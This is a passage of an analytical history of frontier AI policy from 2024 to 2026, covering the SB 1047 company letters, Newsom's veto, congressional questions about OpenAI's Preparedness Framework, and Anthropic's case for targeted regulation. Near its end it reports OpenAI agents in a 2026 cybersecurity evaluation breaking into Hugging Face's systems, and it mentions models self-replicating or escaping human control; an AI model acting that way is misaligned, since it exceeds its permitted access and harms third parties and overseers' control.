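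Its best answer was to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the leading closed models gain a dangerous ability and open models usually follow a year later, officials have about a year to prepare or act. This works only while there is a gap, and only if the government learns promptly what the closed models can do. In 2024 the government relied on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to volunteer much of that information.

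## Company letters on California's SB 1047, summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to have a written safety policy. Anthropic asked lawmakers to change the bill's enforcement provisions, then judged the amended version probably worth having. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a "safety and security protocol", similar to what the companies called a safety framework. According to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer would then have to assess the finished model's risks,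 subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee this, and the state could sue a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

### Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if the committee adopted all of Anthropic's proposed amendments, and wrote that it "may or may not" do so if the committee adopted only some.

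Anthropic compared the protocols SB 1047 would require with its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It had applied the RSP to two major product launches and found that it was effective and a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million on training a model. It therefore accepted that the law should require developers to have such a plan and be honest about it, and should give them a reason to make it work.

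Anthropic objected to officials judging a developer's safety protocol in advance. Under the bill, the protocol had to include enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write. Anthropic doubted that anyone knew what good guidance would contain. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Officials who had never built a frontier model might require the wrong tests, and companies would then have to keep running them.

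This is good evidence that a detailed rulebook would have been premature. It is weaker evidence that outsiders cannot judge a protocol, because Anderson-Samways and colleagues had found, just by reading the RSP, that some of its thresholds were too vague to verify.

Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, because an agency with a broad, vague mandate might harm start-ups or follow a political agenda. It proposed giving the existing Government Operations Agency only the power to raise the cost and computing-power thresholds, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. It did not propose letting the agency lower them as algorithms improved.

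In place of the state's powers, Anthropic proposed the following scheme:

1. A developer of a model that costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish a protocol, but the state does not prescribe what is in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state can act only if the developer fails to write, publish or follow its protocol, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent risk of catastrophe.
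3. If a catastrophe happens and a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Anthropic explained the liability rule by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way of preventing the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate how people might misuse the model and to take reasonable precautions.

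The letter differs clearly from Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023, when he asked for mandatory tests before release. Anthropic cited that testimony in the letter only as evidence of the danger.

### An invented incident under the liability rule

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model. Its published protocol requires staff to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, but only with the safeguards on. The model passes, and the company sells access to it and a service that lets customers fine-tune it. A criminal gang uses the service to train away the model's refusals, then uses the model to help shut down hospital computers across several states, causing $800 million in damage.

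Under Anthropic's scheme, the state would probably have had no grounds to act before the attack, because the company had published a protocol, followed it and described it truthfully, and nobody knew that a catastrophe was imminent.

The hospitals sue. The attack meets the bill's definition of a catastrophe, which is mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, so the special rule applies. The court has to decide whether the company took "reasonable care", and the quality of its protocol is one factor. The hospitals show that other leading developers tested their models without safeguards or after fine-tuning, so this protocol fell short of best practice. They must also show that the gap contributed to the attack, so they argue that testing a fine-tuned model would have revealed the danger and led the company to restrict the service. If the court agrees, the company pays part of the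 damages.

The hospitals would have a harder case if the gang could have done the same damage with a freely available model, because the missing test might then have made no difference. They might also lose if no developer had thought of testing fine-tuned models, since the protocol would have been as good as any other developer's. Anthropic's wording allowed courts to consider "relevant standards" as well as best practice, which would help the hospitals if a body such as NIST had published any. Without such standards, courts would judge a developer by industry practice, even if the whole industry was careless.

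The rule gives a developer a reason to keep improving its tests, because a court could judge its precautions in a lawsuit years later. If the developer only had to satisfy an official checklist, it could stop once it had done so.

### Whether the law can wait for a catastrophe

One objection is that a lawsuit can't help patients who died while the hospital computers were down, and the threat of one may be much too weak to make a company careful beforehand. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. On financial grounds alone, it would spend at most a tenth of what the risk justifies.

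Liability also has little influence on executives who think a catastrophe is impossible. Anthropic considered this an advantage of its scheme, because honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". The argument does not account for people outside the company, who would bear most of the harm if the sceptics were wrong.

The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely. In CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), he says companies' voluntary promises were not enough for him because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years". The House of Lords committee had drawn the same lesson from Altman's dismissal and return.

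A researcher at a leading AI company told The Nation that safety colleagues seemed broadly to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The magazine noted that Anthropic had taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon. That investment is a reason to read the letter carefully, but Anthropic had asked to keep developers liable for other people's misuse, the part of the bill that much of the industry disliked most.

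Anthropic agreed with its critics that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It argued that developers knew better than officials which precautions worked, and that wrong rules could lock the industry into poor practices. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) added that prescriptive rules might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two to three years. But it also expected that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years, so by its own estimates this could happen before prescriptive rules were in place.

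Anthropic's exception for imminent risks could have covered some of that gap if officials learned of a risk in time, but several of its other amendments would have made timely notice less likely. Developers would publish a redacted protocol and keep the full copy themselves instead of filing it with the state. They would have 15 days to report a safety incident rather than 72 hours, because Anthropic thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. The bill's whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported false statements or breaches of the protocol, but apparently not those who thought the protocol itself was dangerously weak.

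### The amended bill and Anthropic's second letter

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had proposed.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
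| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly done, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce any part of the bill |
| Make the quality of a protocol count in deciding liability | Done |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud companies | Not done |
| Allow more time to report incidents | Not done |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not done |

NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* explains that developers still had to be able to shut down their models and take "reasonable care" that the models did not cause a catastrophe. They also had to undergo audits but did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

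Anthropic now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. This was weaker than the support it had promised in July if all of Anthropic's amendments were adopted, and Amodei did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic discussed the bill again that October, when it argued for narrowly targeted regulation.

Amodei saw honesty as the bill's main benefit. Some companies still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and outsiders could not check whether a company followed its policy or what its tests had found. The bill would require every developer of a covered model to adopt a safety protocol and tell the truth about it. Amodei thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak protocol and face only public disapproval, so he also valued the link between the protocol and liability.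 He suggested other ways to strengthen companies' incentives, such as regulating insurance or creating private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use the law. The Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The agency might therefore influence the content of protocols indirectly, even though its guidance on them was not binding. Amodei thought this probably would not happen, and that the burdens were manageable if officials showed restraint.

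### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them (OpenAI 2024).

Kwon's best argument was that federal agencies have far more expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats than California does. He feared that states would compete with them for the few people who understood both weapons and AI. He also argued that different rules in each state would slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China. Anthropic partly agreed, writing that such threats might in theory be best handled federally, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and suggested that California could draw on federal guidance in its own rules.

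Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None would by itself require OpenAI to write a protocol or test a model. He left states to deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and to help build data centres and power plants.

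Kwon cited the White House commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of OpenAI's practice. He did not mention the Preparedness Framework, although it was the OpenAI document closest to what the bill would have required. He proposed no amendments, so the letter does not show which duties OpenAI would have accepted if California had legislated anyway.

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its opposition to the bill left them "disappointed but not surprised". They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table".

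Altman's 2023 licensing proposal went much further than SB 1047, which would have let developers train and release models without permission as long as they met the bill's requirements.

Kwon's letter contains a partial reply, because he wrote that OpenAI had been clear about its support for federal regulation. Altman had made his proposal to Congress, so the company could consistently want strict national rules while opposing a state law. But the federal bills OpenAI endorsed in 2024 were much weaker than the licensing scheme he had described. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal alternatives "woefully inadequate" and added that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed its own.

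They also argued that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements voluntarily, at the White House and in Seoul, and that its opposition raised doubts about those promises. This inference is a little too strong, because a company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide how well it has kept it. OpenAI did not make that argument in its letter, though it would have been more relevant than the letter's warnings about patchwork laws.

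Kwon also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the law would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune (2024)). A company could avoid the bill only by keeping its models out of the state. Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who thought some might do that. Wiener had heard similar predictions about California's 2018 privacy law, and told an audience of start-up founders that the exodus never happened.

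### Google and the industry coalition

Google's objections were similar to OpenAI's. Korte and Gardiner (2024), in *Big Tech and the little guy*, reported that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's office in June. She argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. CalMatters quotes Google as saying SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The wording may not be Google's alone, as a report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar claim to Meta.

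Friend's point about known risks describes the bill accurately but is a weak objection to it, because the bill was written to deal with catastrophes that had not yet happened. In May, Google DeepMind had itself published a framework for future models with dangerous abilities.

The August amendments did not satisfy the wider industry. In a coalition letter of 23 August published by the trade association CCIA (2024), opponents acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training, but still complained of "untenable liability risks on developers". Meta had argued in June that developers would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for misuse they could not prevent. Anthropic's amendments had therefore kept developer liability, the part of the bill that many other companies most wanted to remove.

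### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

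Newsom's first complaint was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a real weakness in such thresholds, but a law that also covered smaller models would have placed duties on many of the start-ups and researchers that opponents of SB 1047 said they wanted to protect.

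Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. IBM and Google had made similar arguments in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the governor had exaggerated the burden, since the bill mostly required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

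Newsom wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do and how quickly they were improving. He cited guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and his own administration's studies of threats to California's infrastructure. The companies held much of the evidence, though, and SB 1047 would have made some of it public through protocols and audits. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53.

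## Senators' questions about whether OpenAI kept to its own framework, 2024

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI for evidence that it was keeping its safety promises. Employees had just complained to a newspaper that the company rushed testing of its new model, GPT-4o. OpenAI replied mostly by describing its policies, which gave the senators little help in checking whether staff followed them.

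### The dispute over GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, its first new flagship model since it had published the Preparedness Framework five months earlier. In July, employees warned in The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). In an August letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) quoted a former employee from the Post's report, who called the safety work "rushed and not very solid" and linked the rush to shipping dates.

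OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. CapEdge, a financial information site, carried the statement.

Both accounts could be true. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to score a model before release, but it set no minimum time for the tests. On 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, which rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a "medium" model, so by the company's own scores it followed the rules. But the employees complained that testers had too little time to produce reliable scores, so the scores cannot show whether the employees were right.

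### The twelve questions and OpenAI's reply

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues sent Altman a letter on 22 July with twelve questions and a deadline of 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked about testing, security and the treatment of staff, and requested documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments. The senators did not mention the Preparedness Framework in their questions or ask which tests it had required for GPT-4o, when staff ran them or who approved the result.

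In OpenAI's reply of 31 July, Jason Kwon wrote that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

In a social media post at about the same time, OpenAI summarised its Preparedness Framework as a promise not to release a model that "crosses a 'medium' risk threshold" until it had put sufficient safeguards in place. Under the framework, a model that reached "medium", as GPT-4o did, could be released without further safeguards, but a senator could easily have read the post to mean that "medium" triggered new precautions.

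The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what steps it had taken to do so. If it did not plan to keep the promise, they asked for the actual percentage. They cited a Fortune report that the company had never fulfilled the promise.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI continued to uphold its commitment, which he described as devoting to safety, over several years, at least 20% of the computing resources the company "had secured" by July 2023. This is much less than 20% of everything OpenAI would go on to acquire. For example, if it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 units four years later, it could keep the promise by using 20 units for safety, or 2% of the later total, and could leave most of that use until the end of the period.

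Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. That is partly right, because OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing power for one problem, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had created a "Superalignment" team to lead that work. Counting all safety research towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. Kwon did not give the senators a figure for the computing power safety researchers had received.

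OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing these agreements. Kwon confirmed that it would, except where the company and the employee had each promised not to disparage the other. In May, OpenAI had told current and former staff about the change, and it followed up in July.

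The senators also asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers, the occasional share sales that the company arranged. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended largely on these sales to turn their shares into money. An excluded critic would keep the shares but might be unable to sell them. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the question about sales.

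Kwon also described an anonymous "Integrity Line", which OpenAI had opened in March 2024 for concerns about safety or breaches of law and policy. In its employee handbook, OpenAI prohibited retaliation and told staff they could report to any government agency. The senators had also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and he did not answer directly.

The senators asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release and have a role in its governance. Kwon replied that a new safety and security committee was reviewing the company's processes. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had worked with METR and Apollo Research, which both test models, and that in December 2024 it had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models.

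The senators wanted OpenAI to commit to giving government agencies its next foundation model for testing before deployment. According to Bloomberg, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access. The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within a month. Access would let government scientists look for dangers themselves, which would provide better evidence than a company's description of its own tests. Access alone would not let them stop a release or tell the public what they had found.

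Warren and Trahan followed up on 8 August with questions about how OpenAI's policies worked in practice. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would take precedence if the two conflicted. They asked for every instance in which a product had bypassed the company's safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether the agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or halt a model.

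These questions were better for testing whether OpenAI kept to its own framework, though OpenAI was free not to answer them. A company can forbid retaliation in its handbook and still have a hotline that nobody uses, and only the number of reports and their outcomes would show that.

### What Toner and Saunders told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman and Amodei in 2023 took sworn testimony from four people who had worked in or overseen technology companies, including two formerly of OpenAI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until the crisis over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. William Saunders had worked at the company for three years before resigning in February 2024, and had co-signed the former employees' letter on SB 1047 that August.

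*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) says that serving on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Senator Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. Her first example was the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft, which OpenAI had presented to the British government as a check on releases. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee and reporters had exposed it.

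Toner's other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage the model. People inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

Senator Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 claim that OpenAI used extensive testing and "independent audits" before releasing any new system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner thought it could be an accurate description of the company's activities. In Hendrix's transcript, she says the real questions are how much is enough, who decides and with what incentives. The people who carry out a written commitment decide many of its details, such as who receives which information and whether the safety team helps to design a product or first sees it a couple of weeks before launch. A company can therefore truthfully describe its safety process to Congress even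 if that process had little influence on the product.

She thought the idea behind the Preparedness Framework was good, but reported concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it. She also worried that the company had reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the respected expert it had recruited to run the Preparedness team. Mądry had described the unfinished framework to the Senate's AI forum nine months earlier.

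*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but accused it of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". In answer to a question from Blumenthal, Saunders explained that the company would promise customers a release date, and only then would staff work out how much safety testing they could fit in. He also described long periods in which he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4.

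Saunders did not think OpenAI was ready for a model that scored "high" under its own framework. It would first need to protect the model from theft while testers found out what it could do. Then it would need a way to sell the model for ordinary work without letting anyone get help with a biological weapon, but users could still get around the safeguards on every existing system. A rule against releasing such a model without safeguards would be hardest to keep after the company had spent billions of dollars on it.

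Neither witness had seen the tests of GPT-4o. Toner left before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, and Saunders left three months before the launch. Both had broken with the company's leadership. Their testimony is strong evidence of the pressures inside OpenAI and of what they saw there, such as the weak access controls, but it could not establish whether the company violated its framework in May 2024.

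The witnesses from other companies described similar pressures, which makes it harder to dismiss the testimony as a quarrel with Altman. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that companies usually excluded their responsible-AI staff from critical decisions. She added that these staff struggled to get promoted because they couldn't show managers the bad press they had prevented.

### The laws they wanted

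Toner wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, capability and safety tests, risk management, real-world incidents and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). She also wanted them to disclose internal deployments, in which a company uses a model itself before customers get it. This would cover dangers that a rule tied to public release would miss.

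She did not expect companies to publish everything. Independent auditors could examine confidential records and confirm that a company was being truthful. Congress could require audits for some systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors. This would help with a problem OpenAI had raised in 2023, the difficulty of finding suitable auditors.

Saunders asked for mandatory third-party testing before and after deployment. He insisted that testers share the results, and supported an independent oversight body like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. He did not say who should receive the results or what should happen to a model that did badly.

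American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. No federal law required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, so an employee who revealed that the company had skipped a test might not be protected. Toner said such an employee would have to guess whether the matter was financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission to offer protection. Saunders wanted the law to cover reports of suspected dangers to society as well as suspected crimes, and to name an official contact who would understand the technical issue and could act on it.

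This protection would be broad, and companies could reasonably worry about employees disclosing trade secrets over ordinary disagreements. An open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony partly addresses this worry. Its signatories accepted that staff should first use a confidential channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if one existed.

In a footnote, Toner named the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as voluntary examples of "if-then commitments", which she considered a helpful basis for oversight. Saunders likewise thought that announcing in advance the requirements for dangerous models could protect the public without stopping innovation, but he objected that no law enforced them.

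### Why outsiders could not check

To confirm that OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework, an outsider would have needed to know which version of the model staff tested, when they tested it, how hard testers had tried to draw out its abilities, what the results were, and who had approved the release. OpenAI held all of these records and chose which to publish.

A system card supplies some of this information, but a reassuring result is hard to judge without knowing how thoroughly the model was tested. If testers find no dangerous ability after a few days, the model may be harmless, or they may have needed more time. The UK parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 had a similar problem because Google would not give them details of its outside tests.

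Senator Alex Padilla asked how Congress could tell whether the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were working. Toner replied that it would be difficult from the outside because she expected much of the testing to happen in private, which she thought was reasonable. She advised Congress to ask the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed. Asking the institute would give legislators an independent source, but only for the tests it ran itself.

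### Breaking a framework, keeping a weak one and changing it

Much of the argument about OpenAI in 2024 ran together three complaints that call for different remedies.

A company breaks its framework if it skips a required test or releases a model that its rules forbid it to release. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India is a clearer breach of an internal rule, though it happened before the Preparedness Framework existed. An auditor with access to the records could find such a breach, and an employee with whistleblower protection could report it.

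A company can also comply fully with a weak framework. If the policy requires a test but sets no standard for it, a hurried test may be enough. Auditing the company against its own policy would not fix this, so someone else would have to set a minimum standard.

Finally, a company can change its framework before the old version restricts it. OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the categories it tracked, planning to handle that risk through other policies, and kept only two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI explains in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that a "High" model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before deployment, while a "Critical" model needs them before further development. Both versions depend on judgement, but the older one at least required OpenAI to grade the model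 with its safeguards in place.

The change that drew the most criticism lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. Under conditions OpenAI set for itself, it must first confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

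OpenAI justified the clause by marginal risk, an idea it had also used in the consultation on open model weights. If a rival's unprotected model can already guide someone through making a pathogen, anyone OpenAI's model refuses can use that one instead. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then frustrate legitimate biologists and prevent few attacks.

The reasoning is sound if the two models offer the same help to the same people. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is more reliable at one difficult step, or if an attacker can use each model to check the other's answers. It hardly applies to a model that might escape human control, because a second such model adds its own danger. OpenAI would judge for itself which case it was in. Staying more protective than a rival also requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards. If every leading developer adopted the same clause, one careless release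 could let all of them loosen their rules.

OpenAI did not break its framework by adding this clause, and it announced the change. Anthropic has also revised its policy. But a legislator reassured by the 2023 version would have been relying on terms that OpenAI could change without asking anyone outside the company. A law could require companies to give notice of such changes and explain them, or set certain safeguards that companies may not weaken.

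### Congressional scrutiny in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI how it had classified the models involved under the Preparedness Framework. The senators had not asked this kind of question in 2024.

OpenAI replied, but Casar complained in a follow-up letter that it had left this question open. He asked what level OpenAI had assigned, when it had done so, who had decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. He also wrote that OpenAI's own security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations had continued each time. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that there were earlier incidents in May and June, but it had not described them or said how many there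 were.

In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Hawley had begun investigating OpenAI over the breach. Two years earlier, he had asked Toner whether Altman's account of the company's safety process was accurate. OpenAI could choose which records to hand over in 2024, but it will not have that choice if a committee backs the new inquiry with a subpoena.

By 2026, OpenAI had moved closer to some of what Toner and Saunders wanted. In a post that year, it called for mandatory national regulation with common testing requirements, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents, and urged Congress to act before adjourning.

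## Anthropic's case for narrowly targeted regulation, October 2024

On 31 October 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*. The company asked governments to require frontier developers to publish safety policies like its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to give developers a reason to make those policies effective, and to keep the law simple. After spending the summer on the clauses of SB 1047, Anthropic was now proposing principles that any legislature could use.

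### Why Anthropic wanted action within eighteen months

Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026. It argued that models were quickly improving at skills that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and its evidence came mainly from two standard tests.

SWE-bench measures whether an AI system can fix real software problems. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the benchmark's problems in October 2023, the coding agent Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. On its hardest section, the best model score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, while human experts scored 81.2%.

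Anthropic added that its own testers had found current models could already assist with many offensive hacking tasks. It also cited the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs.

The coding figures make progress look somewhat faster than it was, because the 49% comes from a later version of SWE-bench that removed many of the original's faulty problems. A high score on a science exam also falls far short of showing that a model can help someone build a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that a frontier model gave only "relatively small" extra help compared with the internet and existing software, though it thought this help was growing rapidly. Anthropic gave no figure for this extra help, which matters more for policy than either benchmark.

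Anthropic also did not explain why it chose eighteen months, but the deadline fits its earlier forecast. About a year before the post, it had warned of real cyber and weapons risks within two to three years, or roughly between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The eighteen months would end in April 2026, in the middle of that period. Since a new law usually takes time to come into force, the deadline was, if anything, rather late by Anthropic's own forecast.

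Anthropic also wanted legislation soon because it expected governments that waited for something to go wrong to write a bad law in a hurry. Such a law might hold back useful AI without preventing the next disaster. But a legislature that acts early has to guess what the danger will look like. Anthropic had made this objection itself when it opposed detailed rules in SB 1047, so it proposed legislating early but narrowly.

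The forecast about cyber risks has proved fairly accurate. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed very real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. The call for quick action had much less success. In February 2026, two months before the deadline, Anthropic wrote that discussion of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

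### What a year under the RSP showed

Anthropic based its proposals on a year under the RSP, after which it was "fundamentally convinced" that companies could comply with such policies "while remaining competitive in the marketplace".

Anthropic described several benefits of its policy besides the faster hiring that Amodei had mentioned at Bletchley. It said the policy had forced managers to turn abstract worries about catastrophe into specific accounts of who might do what with a model. Much of the work the policy required also helped Anthropic keep its promises to the White House and at Bletchley.

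Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had reported on the company's first review of its own compliance. Staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late. They had been unsure how to record changes to some provisional tests. Standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, might also have slightly improved its performance in some tests. Anthropic concluded that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

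The last fault is the most serious, because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities may sell a dangerous one without knowing it. Anthropic was candid in reporting this fault and still believed that its models were well below the thresholds, but readers had only the company's word that they were.

A larger weakness is that Anthropic had not had to carry out the most demanding parts of its policy during that year. All of its models were still at ASL-2, the level that the company said reflected current industry practice, and it had not had to put ASL-3 safeguards into operation or pause. Its experience therefore showed that a company can run evaluations, write reports and still compete. This matters because opponents of SB 1047 had often treated even that as a heavy burden, but it is not evidence that a company can stop training while its rivals carry on.

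Anthropic had also just rewritten the rules it found awkward. In the edition that took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic loosened several requirements:

- Staff would run full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, instead of every three months. Quarterly tests had left them too little time to make the tests better.
- The company dropped the rule that set testers' effort at 1% of the original training cost, and the sixfold safety margin. It would instead try to match the effort of a realistic attacker.
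- Early signs that a model could copy and sustain itself would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards, only further testing.

Other changes were stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. This partly met the burden of proof that Yoshua Bengio had wanted in 2023. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 safeguards, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues had found missing from the first version. It added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, and promised an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards were effective.

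Most of these changes were sensible. They also show that the RSP was workable partly because Anthropic could amend it whenever a rule proved clumsy, which a company bound by a statute cannot do. Amodei accepted this in his 2026 essay. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, those that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the company's compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turned out to be missing from the list. That is a good argument for a short, flexible law, but it makes the RSP's smooth first year weaker evidence that a legal version would run as smoothly.

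### The three requirements

Anthropic thought an effective law needed three elements: transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and simplicity.

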